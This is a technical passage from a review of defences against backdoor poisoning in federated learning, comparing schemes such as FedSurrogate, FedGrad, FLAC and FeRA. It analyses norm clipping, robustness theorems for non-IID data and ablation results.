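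The two corrections can also undo each other. If most trusted clients score between 0.06 and 0.10, a client at 0.20 is an outlier and becomes a suspect. But if the suspects' median is above 0.4, ε is 0.4 and the client immediately returns to the trusted group, with only its weight reduced.

In the third stage, the server treats the remaining suspects as malicious but does not drop them. It replaces each suspect's critical layers with those of the trusted client nearest to it on those layers, and leaves the suspect's other layers unchanged. The server then averages all the models with a weight of 1 for clients that were trusted throughout, 0.7 for readmitted clients and 0.3 for those with replaced layers.

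With 14 trusted clients, two readmitted and four with replaced layers, the weights add up to 16.6. Each of the four contributes 1.8% of the average, compared with 5% if all 20 clients counted equally. If one of the four is honest, its non-critical layers still count at this reduced weight, but its critical layers are lost. Clients differ most on these layers, so they may contain what the client has learned about rare classes.

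The choice of donor has a weakness when the earlier stages miss an attacker. Attackers tend to resemble each other, so the missed attacker is likely to be the nearest "trusted" client to the three the server has caught. The server would then copy the missed attacker's critical layers into all three. If the other 16 clients are trusted, the missed attacker's share of those layers would be 10.6%, compared with 5.9% if the server had dropped the three it caught.

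### Which of FedSurrogate's scores are benign?

Abacha and colleagues contradict themselves about the score in the second stage. They write that it is high for benign clients and low for adversaries, but their rules demote clients with high scores and readmit those with low ones. They also write that the suspects' median score is high when most suspects are adversaries, which fits the rules but not the definition.

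The score from their formula depends on whether a client has moved further than average in the average direction, because w_j − w* equals the client's update minus the average update. This is not alignment in the usual sense, since two clients whose updates both point exactly in the average direction can receive opposite scores. If one update is 1.2 times as long as the average update and the other 0.8 times, the raw scores are +1 and −1. In the experiments, malicious clients train for five passes over their data and benign clients for two, so malicious updates are probably longer and score higher. If so, the rules are right but the definition is wrong, and the check partly detects the extra training, which an attacker could skip.

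The test of different values of ζ also suggests that low-scoring suspects were mostly benign. Raising ζ allows more of them to return. When ζ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the false-positive rate fell from 24.7% to 3.7%, while the true-positive rate was 99.8% at both values. If low scorers were mostly attackers, readmitting more of them should have lowered the true-positive rate.

*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an older defence, uses almost the same expression, running mean and cut-off as FedSurrogate. It states that malicious clients score high, as FedSurrogate's rules imply. But its gradient has the opposite sign to FedSurrogate's update, so a high score in one scheme corresponds to a low score in the other, and the similarity does not show which FedSurrogate scores are benign. The evidence favours reading low scores as benign. Anyone who reimplements FedSurrogate should still check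 the sign against the public code, because the wrong sign would readmit attackers and demote honest clients.

### FedGrad and Trust-Then-Inspect: keeping a record of each client

FedGrad inspects only the network's last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. Training on images of one class pushes that class's row in one direction and the other rows in the opposite direction, so the changes in the rows indicate which classes a client trained on. Attackers who all relabel images as the same target class should therefore change the rows in similar ways.

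Two filters use this layer. The soft filter computes the score described above and flags every client whose running mean exceeds min(0.5, the median of all clients in the round). Since the cut-off cannot exceed the median, the filter flags about half of the clients even if none is malicious. In the example federation it flags at least ten clients, at least six of them honest, so its false-positive rate is at least 37.5%. This is close to the 36% that Nguyen and colleagues measured for this filter alone when a quarter of the clients were malicious.

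The hard filter starts after a set number of rounds, when honest models have become more similar. It divides the clients into two groups by the pattern of their similarities to one another, which it also averages across rounds. It then finds the client with the best Krum score and flags the group without that client, so this filter, too, always flags at least one client.

FedGrad combines the two lists of suspects, then releases some of them based on past verdicts. A client receives 0.25 points for each round in which the filters flag it and 1 point for any other round. The server releases it if its average is above 0.75, which means the filters have flagged it in fewer than a third of its rounds. This corrects occasional errors but does not help an honest client that is flagged in most rounds because its data are unusual. FedGrad drops the whole update of every client that remains on the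 list.

The defence in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a record of each client, but for a setting where the server cannot normally see individual updates. In over-the-air federated learning, clients transmit at the same time and their radio signals add up, so the server receives only the sum. This saves bandwidth but rules out most of the defences described so far.

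Trust-Then-Inspect asks each client to report a few statistics about its own update. For images, these are the update's direction relative to the global model, its relative length, and the share of its squared length that lies in the largest 1% of coordinates. The server combines these statistics into a trust score and ranks the clients by this score. The top 50% transmit together as usual, the next 30% send their updates individually for inspection, and the server rejects the bottom 20% without further checks. With 20 clients, it rejects four in every round, even if all are honest.

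At each layer, the server divides the suspects' updates into two groups using features such as sign counts and length. It favours the group that is closer to the trusted average and has the better record. The server includes a suspect's update in the aggregate if it falls into the favoured group on at least 60% of the layers. It accepts or rejects the whole update, so it does not keep the good layers of a rejected update or clip the bad layers of an accepted one.

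A client gains one reputation point for every round in which the server uses its update. After a warm-up period, the server excludes any client whose total is below the median minus the median absolute deviation (MAD). If more than half of the clients have never missed a round, their totals are equal and the MAD is zero, so a single earlier rejection is enough to exclude a client. An excluded client gains no more points, so it cannot catch up while the others keep gaining them.

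The scheme also relies on clients to report their statistics honestly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and assume a trusted reporting interface, so an attacker can shape its update to produce good statistics but cannot report false ones.

### FLD and FLAC: finer detection, but whole clients removed

FedSurrogate is based on the idea that a few layers carry most of the backdoor. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD*, also inspect each layer but require evidence from many of them. Their scheme calculates a COF score for each layer of each client's model and flags the layer if its score is at least 3 MADs above or below the median. It removes clients that have at least half of their layers flagged and averages the complete models of the rest.

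FLD's rule tolerates chance deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 4% would lie more than 3 MADs from the median, so in a deep network nearly every honest client would have a layer flagged now and then. But the rule also lets through an attacker that changes only a few layers. In an 18-layer network, a client with eight clearly abnormal layers stays in at full weight, while one with nine has all 18 removed, including the layers that passed. FLD clips nothing, so no later step limits the effect of what the filter misses.

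*A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, presents FLAC, which groups clients by a mixture of two cosine distances. One compares the clients' complete models, with the output layer counting 1.5 times as much as the rest. The other compares how each client's model has changed over the past three rounds.

The server clusters the clients in two ways. For the coarse grouping, it connects all clients by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and cuts the longest link. It treats the tighter of the two resulting groups as the attackers. Like FoolsGold, it assumes that attackers resemble each other because they share a goal, so it can also flag honest clients that have similar data. For the fine grouping, the server uses DBSCAN, another density-based clustering algorithm, and flags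 the client with the highest variance. It then drops every client that either method flagged. If that would remove more than half of the clients, it ignores the clustering for that round.

FLAC then clips the remaining models. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across the supposedly benign clients, adds three standard deviations to the mean, and uses the length of the resulting vector as the bound. Yuan and colleagues apply this bound to each complete model, not to the update or to single layers. Because all the models share the same starting point w, their lengths differ little, and the bound is loose. If honest updates are a tenth as long as w and at right angles to it and to each other, and the model's positive and negative weights roughly balance, an update can be nearly three times as long as an honest one before the server clips it. When the server does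 clip a model, it also shrinks the part that came from w.

The published aggregation formula appears to contain an error. It sums over C_p, which Yuan and colleagues define as the set of malicious clients. Taken literally, it would average the attackers and discard everyone else. The sum should presumably be over C_b, the benign set.

### FeRA and FL-PLAS: keep every client

FeRA, the scheme in *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025), keeps flagged updates but multiplies them by 0.1. The server holds 64 examples, runs them through every client's model, and measures how much the internal activations (the values the network computes before its final answer) differ from the global model's. Obioma and colleagues found that these differences varied less in backdoored models, because an attacker needs the trigger to produce the same result every time.

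FeRA flags a client in either of two cases. In the first, the client is in the lower half for this variation, in the lower half for similarity to the global model and in the top 40% for similarity to another client. If the three rankings were independent, about 10% of honest clients would meet all three conditions by chance. In the second case, the variation is more than 6 MADs above the median, a sign that the attacker has enlarged its update. FeRA runs both tests in parallel and reaches a single verdict, so it has no second check.

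Obioma and colleagues call the reduction clipping, but it differs from clipping as defined earlier because the factor does not depend on the update's length. A flagged update ten times as long as normal still has the effect of an ordinary one. A flagged honest client with a normal update loses 90% of its influence, although clipping might have left the update unchanged. If all 20 clients have equal amounts of data and the server flags four, each of the four contributes 0.5% instead of 5%. The server does not redistribute the missing weight, so the global model takes a slightly smaller step.

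*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a set of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a class. Clients upload only the extractor. The server averages the extractors without judging any client and sends the result back, and each client combines it with its own classifier. An attacker can still influence which features the shared extractor computes, but cannot directly train an honest client's classifier to connect the trigger with the target class. The method therefore does not need an honest majority.

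In exchange, no client benefits from other clients' classifier training. This matters most for label skew, because a client's private classifier is trained on few examples of some classes. There is also no complete global model to give to a new client that has no labelled data. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure accuracy and attack success on each benign client's model and average the results, whereas the figures for the other schemes describe one shared model.

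### What the extra steps cost

Each extra check adds settings. FedSurrogate requires choosing the number of critical layers, the fixed layers for the second stage, ζ, the width of the outlier range and two reduced weights. Abacha and colleagues chose ζ by comparing true-positive and false-positive rates at five values, which requires knowing who the attackers are. Ma and colleagues face the same difficulty with the weights in their trust score, which they set before deployment by running complete training simulations under representative attacks. The weights may therefore suit those attacks better than others.

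Keeping records across rounds requires the server to recognise returning clients, so clients cannot take part anonymously. FedSurrogate stores only one score and one counter per client, while FedGrad stores similarities for every pair of clients. FLAC requires each client's complete model from three rounds earlier, which exists only if the client took part in that round. This is rare in large federations that select only a few clients per round.

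Records also react slowly to changes in behaviour, which protects honest clients that have a few bad rounds but also attackers that behaved well earlier. FedSurrogate's running mean gives every past round the same weight. If a client has averaged 0.2 over 50 rounds and then turns malicious, scoring 1 in every round, its mean stays below the cap of 0.4 for another 16 rounds. In FedGrad, a client that the filters have not flagged in 30 rounds can be flagged in each of the next 14 and still return each time.

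Both schemes readmit some updates to lose fewer honest ones, but this gives attackers another way in, because a malicious update has to pass only one of two checks. FedDLAD can readmit it if it resembles the trusted average, and FedSurrogate if its score is low. The lower weights in FedSurrogate limit the damage from a mistaken readmission, whereas FedDLAD gives readmitted clients, on average, the same weight as trusted ones.

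### The fourteen schemes compared

In the table, a scheme has a second inspection only if the server reconsiders an earlier verdict, so two tests that lead to one decision count as one inspection. In the clipping column, "no" marks schemes that inspect individual layers but do not clip them.

| Scheme | What the server keeps | Inspections per round | Clipping | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
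| Krum | one whole update | 1 | none | honest updates lie close together |
| FoolsGold | all updates, with reduced or zero weight for similar ones | 1 | none | honest clients differ more than attackers do |
| FLTrust | updates within 90 degrees of the server's own | 1 | none; gives all updates the same length | the server's examples represent the clients' data |
| Robust learning rate | all updates, but reversed on disputed coordinates | no verdict on clients; one vote per coordinate | none in the basic version | most honest clients agree on a parameter's direction |
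| FLAME | whole updates in the main cluster | 1 | whole update | more than half of the clients form one dense group |
| AlignIns | whole updates that pass both tests | 1 | whole update | honest clients have similar directions and signs |
| FedDLAD | trusted and pardoned updates, with outlying coordinates reversed | 2, plus a test of every coordinate | none | honest suspects resemble the trusted average |
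| FedSurrogate | trusted and readmitted updates, plus the non-critical layers of the others | 2 | no | more than half of the clients agree on the critical layers |
| FedGrad | whole updates of unflagged and released clients | 2 | no | attackers' last layers are more alike than honest clients' |
| FLD | whole models with fewer than half their layers flagged | 1 | no | honest clients look typical on most layers |
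| FLAC | whole models that pass both clusterings | 1 | whole model | attackers are more alike than honest clients |
| Trust-Then-Inspect | whole updates of trusted and accepted clients | up to 3 | no | honest suspects look benign on at least 60% of layers |
| FeRA | all updates, with flagged ones at one tenth | 1 | none; fixed reduction of flagged updates | honest models' activations vary more than attackers' |
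| FL-PLAS | every client's feature extractor, no classifiers | 0 | none | each client can train its own classifier |

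## What mathematical analysis shows about clipping and uneven data

Only three of the fourteen schemes, FLAME, AlignIns and FLAC, use clipping. Mathematical analysis helps to explain how much protection clipping gives, what a separate bound for each layer would change, and why uneven data limit every defence. However, most of the results measure only how far the global model ends up from the one honest clients would have trained. A backdoor may need only a small change to the model, so limiting this distance does not guarantee protection against backdoors.

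### What a length bound limits

Suppose the server clips n updates to length C or less and averages them with equal weights. If m of them are malicious, their sum is at most mC long, so together they move the average by at most

mC/n

in one round. In the example federation, with four attackers among 20 clients and C = 9, the limit is 1.8, however long the updates were before clipping. The limit holds for any attack and any distribution of data, and the server does not need to know who the attackers are.

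If the server weights clients by the number of examples they report, m/n becomes the attackers' share of all reported examples, which the attackers can inflate. Nguyen and colleagues call such weighting insecure for this reason.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping, which they call norm bounding, on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. The server selected 30 clients per round, including one attacker who wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. With bounds of 3, 5 and 10, the attacker could move the average by up to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, while a bound of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little noise. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even the tightest bound rarely affected them.

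Lowering the clipping threshold C stops helping once C is below the length of every honest update, because any further reduction shrinks honest and malicious contributions in the same proportion, as a smaller step size would. Clipping can remove the advantage attackers gain from long updates, but it cannot reduce their influence below their ordinary share, m/n.

### Why a backdoor can still build up

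The limit applies to one round, and attackers can take part in many. A simple model shows what follows. Let b be how far the global model has moved towards the backdoor, a the attackers' contribution per round (at most mC/n), and r the share of the existing backdoor that honest training undoes in each round:

b_new = (1 − r) · b + a

If r is above zero, b levels off at a/r. With a = 0.1, it levels off at 2 if honest clients undo 5% per round, and at 10 if they undo 1%. If they undo nothing, b grows by 0.1 per round and reaches 10 after 100 rounds. A smaller C lowers a/r, but never to zero, so clipping stops the backdoor only if a/r is less than the change the backdoor needs. Clipping also doesn't remove a backdoor already in the model, which fades only as fast as honest training undoes it.

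How much of the backdoor honest clients undo depends on their data. Sun and colleagues allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so honest training worked against the attack. With an artificial trigger, such as a coloured square, honest clients have no correctly labelled images containing the trigger, and r may be close to zero. This may be one reason why the attack in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needed only one malicious client among 20 to defeat norm bounding on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues had left open whether attackers could do better by planning over several rounds.

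Attackers can also easily stay within the clipping bound. The 2023 survey *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* notes that an attacker who knows the threshold can adjust its updates to fit, and that adding a trigger changes an update's length less than flipping labels does.

### Choosing the bound for a whole update

A fixed C becomes looser over time because honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges. Newer defences therefore recalculate the bound each round, often from the median update length, as FLAME does. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) adds a second, lower bound equal to the length of the shortest update. This bound is less secure because a single attacker can lower it by sending a very short update. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive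 Federated Learning* (2026) uses the median length of the updates that pass its filter, as AlignIns does.

*G2uardFL* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) sets the clipping bound to the average of the median update lengths from all rounds so far. This makes the bound steadier but slow to follow the decline in update lengths. If the median is 10 for 50 rounds and then 2 for another 50, the bound at the end is 6, three times the current median. An attacker could then send an update three times as long as a typical honest one without having it clipped.

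### Per-layer clipping comes from privacy research

McMahan and colleagues, who introduced per-layer clipping for privacy, proved that if no update is longer than S, adding or removing one user changes their estimate of the average update by at most S divided by the expected total weight of the users in a round. With 100 equally weighted users and S = 20, this limit is 0.2, the same as mC/n for one attacker. They then added noise in proportion to the limit.

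Their proof uses only the total length S, so any set of layer bounds that allows the same total length gives the same privacy for the same noise. Researchers can therefore divide S between the layers in whatever way gives the best accuracy. They gave each of their model's 11 groups of parameters the same bound, which was about 6 when S was 20. Clipping with S between 10 and 20 had at most a small effect on training speed. They did not test attacks, so their results are not evidence that per-layer clipping stops backdoors.

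A non-exhaustive literature search found no backdoor defence that gives each layer its own clipping bound, and so no rule for choosing such bounds against backdoors. Even defences that examine layers closely clip the update as a whole. For example, Yu and colleagues calculate 29 statistics for each layer to find suspicious clients, but apply a single bound to each client's full update.

FLAME clips whole updates to their median length across clients, which shortens about half of the updates. Clipping each layer to its own median would affect more clients, because about half exceed the median on any one layer. If the lengths of different layers were independent, 87.5% of clients would have at least one layer clipped in a three-layer network, and nearly all would in an 18-layer one. In practice, a client with one long layer often has others, so the difference would be smaller.

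The closest published method removes layers instead of clipping them. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, present LASA, which works as follows:

1. The server keeps the k largest entries of each update and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each layer of each client, it calculates the length and the share of the remaining entries that are positive.
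3. It converts both into the median-based z-score that AlignIns also uses.
4. It averages each layer over the clients whose two scores for that layer lie within fixed limits.

LASA can therefore reject one layer of a client's update and keep the others, which preserves more benign parameters than rejecting the whole update. However, Xu and colleagues designed it against untargeted attacks, which try to ruin the model's overall accuracy. They expected malicious updates to differ strongly from honest ones in length and direction, but backdoor updates may not.

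### A worked example

In an example network with three layers, the per-layer bounds are 6, 6 and 3, and the equivalent bound on the whole update is √(36 + 36 + 9) = 9. A malicious client has put most of its change into the last layer. A benign client with unusual labels also changes the last layer most, because that layer has a separate row of weights for each class.

| | Malicious client | Benign client with unusual labels |
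|---|---|---|
| Layer lengths | 2, 2, 8 | 4, 4, 7 |
| Length of the whole update | 8.49 | 9 |
| After whole-update clipping at 9 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Layer lengths after per-layer clipping | 2, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Share of the last layer removed | 62.5% | 57% |
| Change in the update's direction | 24 degrees | 23 degrees |

Per-layer clipping limits an attack concentrated in one layer more tightly than a bound on the whole update does. If all four attackers in the example federation put their full allowance into the last layer, they could move its average by 1.8 per round under the whole-update bound, but only by 0.6 under the per-layer bounds. With per-layer bounds, they would need three times as many rounds to make the same change, or would have to spread the backdoor over other layers.

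Clipping shortens the benign client's last layer by almost as much. The rule depends only on length, and the two last layers are almost equally long, so no bound can shorten the malicious one to 3 and leave the benign one unchanged. As label skew increases, more honest clients are likely to lose part of their last layer, which contains much of what they have learned about rare classes.

Clipping by layer can change the update's direction, while clipping the whole update does not. This is another drawback, because the last layer may no longer fit the features that the earlier layers have learned. However, each clipped layer keeps its original direction, so the angle between the original and the clipped update is always less than 90 degrees.

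The equal split that McMahan and colleagues used would do worse here, because it gives each layer a bound of 9/√3, or about 5.2. The malicious last layer would keep a length of 5.2 instead of 3, while a client with ordinary lengths of 6, 6 and 3 would have its first two layers each shortened by 13%.

LASA removes layers instead of clipping them, which leads to different errors. Suppose 15 honest clients have last layers of length 3, the unusual client has one of length 7, and four attackers have ones of length 8. The attackers' z-scores are about 2.4 and the unusual client's is about 1.9. A limit of 2 removes all four malicious layers and keeps the benign one in full, which is better than clipping. Other limits can cause larger errors than clipping does. A limit of 1.5 removes the unusual client's benign layer completely, and a limit of 2.5 lets all four malicious layers through at full length.

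Clipping also misses backdoors that change a layer's direction without lengthening it, which is the kind of disagreement that Abacha and colleagues look for.

### Uneven data put a floor under the error

An honest client with rare data and an attacker can send the same update. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turns this observation into a theorem about Byzantine clients, which may send anything.

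Suppose the best value of some parameter is 0 for the data of 16 clients and 1 for the data of the other four. The right value is 0 if the four are attackers, but 0.2, the average over all 20 clients, if they are honest clinics that treat a rare disease. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses is off by at least 0.1 in one of them. More rounds do not help, because attackers can keep sending the same updates the clinics would send.

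In the theorem, δ is the share of malicious clients and ζ² bounds the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any training algorithm, there are sets of clients for which the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model, a measure of how far training is from finished, is at least

constant · δ · ζ²

Doubling the attackers' share doubles this floor, and doubling the spread ζ quadruples it. The theorem describes the worst case, so a particular federation may do better. The theorem holds even when every honest client has a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, which is much easier to optimise than a neural network's.

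Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that a suitable algorithm reaches this lower bound to within a constant factor. Their proof assumes smooth loss functions, unbiased gradients with limited random noise, and an aggregation rule whose error is limited by δ and the spread. In their algorithm, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of training for several passes, so the proof does not directly cover Federated Averaging.

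Bucketing is a proposed way to make older rules such as Krum meet the third condition. The server randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages. This reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s, but a single attacker can contaminate a group. With 20 clients, four attackers and groups of two, the attackers all land in different groups about 69% of the time, which raises the share of contaminated inputs from 20% to 40%. With groups of three, they can contaminate four of the seven groups, a majority.

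*Fixing by Mixing* (2023), a later analysis, adds that bucketing is not guaranteed to reduce the spread in the worst case, even without attackers. A random grouping may put similar clients together, which leaves the group averages as far apart as the clients were and gives attackers their best opportunity in those rounds.

### Clipping copes better than choosing a representative

One argument for clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments support, is that many robust rules are designed to find a typical update, and there may be none when data are uneven. For example, if about half of the clients hold the value 1 and the others hold −1, the true average is near 0, but a median returns 1 or −1.

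The table shows main-task accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with non-IID data. The tests without attackers used 20 clients, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the "mimic" tests, five of 25 clients copied the update of the same honest client, which gave that client too much influence. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

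| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, groups of 2 | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, groups of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping starts from a guess v of the average and limits how far each client can pull the result away from v. With v = 0 it is ordinary whole-update clipping. Centred clipping did almost as well as the plain average in every column because it keeps all clients in the result, including unusual ones. However, someone has to choose the clipping radius, and the right value depends on how much honest clients differ.

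None of this shows that clipping stops backdoors. A mimic attack copies an honest update, so it contains no backdoor. The plain average, which does not protect against backdoors, did best or nearly best throughout.

### When the floor disappears

Karimireddy and colleagues found a case in which the floor does not apply. If one model can fit all honest clients' data perfectly, as a large enough network often can, honest gradients all shrink to zero near the best solution, and attackers can no longer hide among the differences between them. The proof requires the squared spread of honest gradients to be at most B² times the squared length of their average, with B² < 1/(60cδ), where δ is the fraction of attackers and c measures the quality of the aggregation rule. For 20% attackers and c = 1, B must be below about 0.29. Honest gradients must then typically differ from their average by less than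 about 29% of its length, which is unlikely when data are strongly skewed.

The floor and its exception both concern the loss on honest clients' data, and Karimireddy and colleagues state that they study only overall accuracy. Honest data contain no triggers, so a model can fit them perfectly and still have a backdoor. The exception may even favour backdoors, because a network with spare capacity can fit the honest data equally well in many ways, some of which include a backdoor. Sun and colleagues mention a conjecture that backdoors use this spare capacity.

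### The robustness theorem for AlignIns

Xu and colleagues proved a theorem for AlignIns that does address filtering under backdoor attacks on non-IID data. It limits the distance between the output of one round and the average of all benign updates, using a coefficient κ:

κ = (1 + m/(n − 2m)) · ((2/ε + 1)(2ν + ζ²) + 8c²)

Here ν is the random noise in honest gradients, ζ² their spread, and c the clipping bound. The theorem requires m < n/(3 + ε) for some positive ε, a small enough local learning rate, and filter limits loose enough to accept at least n − 2m updates.

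The first condition means that attackers must make up less than a third of the clients, which is stricter than requiring an honest majority. The guarantee weakens quickly as the share of attackers nears a third. With 20 clients, the best possible coefficient of ζ² is about 2.7 for four attackers and about 12 for six, and the theorem no longer applies for seven.

The clipping term creates a bigger problem. The squared terms in κ imply that κ limits a squared distance. AlignIns clips every accepted update to length c, so the length of its output is at most c. The benign average should often be this short too, because averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. When it is, the two are at most 2c apart, so the squared distance between them is at most 4c², even if the filter accepts only attackers. But κ is always at least 8c², so the theorem guarantees less than clipping does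 by itself. Evidence that the filter works must therefore come from experiments.

A second theorem bounds the distance, over many rounds, between the model trained with AlignIns under attack and one trained by Federated Averaging on benign clients alone. The distance stays finite if the server's step size declines fast enough, but the bound grows exponentially with the sum of the squared step sizes. If the step size starts near 1 and falls by 1% per round, the error term is multiplied by more than 10^15 after 150 rounds, which makes the bound far too loose to be of practical use.

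LASA has a similar one-round theorem, with a factor that shrinks as the server sets more entries to zero. The theorem covers layer-by-layer filtering, but Xu and colleagues apply it only to untargeted attacks. Like the theorems for AlignIns, it bounds distance rather than attack success.

### The argument for pairing two kinds of defence

Fenaux and colleagues describe a backdoor attack by its deviation D, the distance between the expected average of the malicious updates and that of the benign ones. They argue that filtering and clipping work best against large deviations. Distant updates stand out because most clients are honest, and clipping removes any advantage from extra length. But the server has to accept some updates to learn, and it will accept a malicious update that is close enough to the benign ones.

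Removing a backdoor after averaging works best against small deviations. The server trains the new global model a little further on a small clean dataset, which draws it towards a model without the backdoor. This removes a weak backdoor quickly, but a strong one needs so much retraining that the model also loses useful knowledge from the clients.

If the filter stops every attack with D above D₁, and the retraining removes every backdoor with D below D₂, an attacker can succeed only when D is between D₂ and D₁. No such range exists if D₂ is at least as large as D₁. A second filter does not help in the same way, because it is also weak against small deviations. Fenaux and colleagues make this criticism of FLAME, whose clustering and clipping both target large deviations. The criticism seems to apply to FedDLAD and FedSurrogate as well, since their second checks again compare updates with each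 other and neither scheme retrains the global model.

The argument assumes that malicious clients are a minority, that the server has a clean dataset, and that all honest data come from one distribution. Fenaux and colleagues put the clean dataset at 1% to 4% of all training data. Uneven data would probably widen the gap, because a filter that accepts diverse honest updates must also accept larger deviations, and a small clean dataset may lack the rare classes that only a few clients hold.

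The claim that the gap can close completely is a conjecture, which Fenaux and colleagues support with experiments. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and of all benign updates, and control of up to eight of 20 clients. With eight malicious clients and IID CIFAR-10 data, retraining combined with FLAME, Krum or a third filter held the attack success rate to between 14% and 36%. On non-IID data (α = 0.5), the range was 13% to 38%. Fenaux and colleagues count these defences as undefeated, but several of the rates exceed the 20% limit that Ye and colleagues set. The defences also lowered main-task accuracy on the IID data by five to ten percentage points.

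Adding retraining helped whole-update clipping less. The attacker needed four malicious clients instead of one, and with four it succeeded on 68% of inputs. Clipping admits every client's update, so an attacker can use the full permitted length in every round, and the resulting backdoor can be too strong for a short retraining to remove.

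## Ablation studies: what each component contributes

An ablation study removes one component of a defence and repeats the experiment with the same data, model and attack. Any change in the result is then due to that component or to chance. Ablations are therefore the most direct evidence of what benign-parameter preservation, the number of inspections and clipping each contribute. Comparing FLAME with FedSurrogate, for example, cannot isolate these effects, because the two defences differ in their filters, clipping, noise and client weights. Robustness to non-IID data is not a removable component, but some ablations use both IID and non-IID data, and the same component can be useless on one and essential on the other.

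### The second inspection

Ding and colleagues added FedDLAD's steps one at a time, starting with the outlier score that divides clients into trusted and untrusted groups, then the quartile step, which reverses outlying values, and finally the pardon. They used Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy, in percent.

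| Data | Steps in use | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | grouping only | 0.3 / 90.4 | 0.5 / 92.1 | 0.4 / 76.1 |
| IID | grouping and quartiles | 0.2 / 90.1 | 0.4 / 92.0 | 0.7 / 76.5 |
| IID | all three | 0.3 / 90.7 | 0.7 / 93.1 | 1.0 / 78.5 |
| Non-IID | grouping only | 96.3 / 87.0 | 85.6 / 88.6 | 50.0 / 73.3 |
| Non-IID | grouping and quartiles | 1.8 / 86.7 | 1.8 / 89.3 | 8.2 / 74.4 |
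| Non-IID | all three | 3.5 / 87.7 | 0.5 / 90.4 | 4.7 / 76.2 |

On IID data, the grouping alone stopped the attack almost completely, so the quartile step could add little. On the non-IID versions of Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the attack succeeded about as often with the grouping alone as with no defence. Adding the quartile step reduced the average attack success rate on non-IID data from 77.3% to 3.9%.

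This is strong evidence that FedDLAD's first decision is not enough on non-IID data, but weaker evidence for inspecting clients twice, because the quartile step tests coordinates without rechecking which clients to trust. Ding and colleagues did not test the reversal without the grouping, so it might work nearly as well with no inspection of clients.

Setting the outlying values to zero or replacing them with the median left the attack success rate above 40% on CIFAR-10, and both methods did worse on the other datasets. Reversing the signs of these values gave an average attack success rate of 2.4% over four datasets. Part of the backdoor probably lies within the range the quartiles permit, so deleting the values outside that range is not enough, whereas reversing them also counteracts the part that remains.

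The reversal also affects unusual honest values, but adding the quartile step changed overall accuracy by only −0.3 to +1.1 points in the six comparisons. Because these figures are averages, accuracy could still have fallen further on a rare class that only one or two clients hold.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With the complete defence, the attack success rate on non-IID Fashion-MNIST is 3.5% in the ablation but 0.7% in the paper's main experiments, at both α = 0.5 and α = 1. Ding and colleagues do not state which α or which attack they used in the ablation, and they do not report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

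Combining several tests in a single inspection can also help. AlignIns evaluates its sign and cosine tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. On non-IID data, the attack succeeded on 94.1% of inputs when the server used only the sign test, 77.6% with only the cosine test, and 47.0% with both. On IID data, either test alone kept the rate below 4%.

FLAC's two clustering methods, minimum spanning tree and DBSCAN, also complement each other. On a dataset of household electricity use, Yuan and colleagues found that the two methods together detected 213 attackers. The minimum spanning tree detected 170 and DBSCAN 165, including 122 that both detected, so either alone would have missed more than 40.

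None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of inspections. That would require comparing a defence that combines its tests into a single decision with one that applies the same tests in sequence and lets the later test overturn the earlier result.

### Readmitting flagged clients

FedDLAD's pardon raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points on non-IID data (1.3 on average) and by 0.6 to 2.0 points on IID data (1.2 on average). It helped about as much on IID data, although Ding and colleagues present it mainly as a remedy for mistakes caused by non-IID data. The grouping apparently excludes useful honest clients in both cases.

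The pardon did not noticeably help the attackers. On non-IID data, attack success rose by 1.7 points on Fashion-MNIST and fell on the other two datasets. However, the quartile step had already reversed outlying values in the updates the server readmitted. Ding and colleagues did not test the grouping and the pardon together without that step, so their results do not show whether readmission is safe on its own.

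Abacha and colleagues added FedSurrogate's components one by one on CIFAR-10 under the full-trigger attack. Every component raised accuracy, and readmitting suspects raised it most, by 1.56 points. On the same dataset, FedDLAD's pardon added 1.8 points with non-IID data. These similar gains from different defences and networks make it more likely that readmission has a real but modest benefit.

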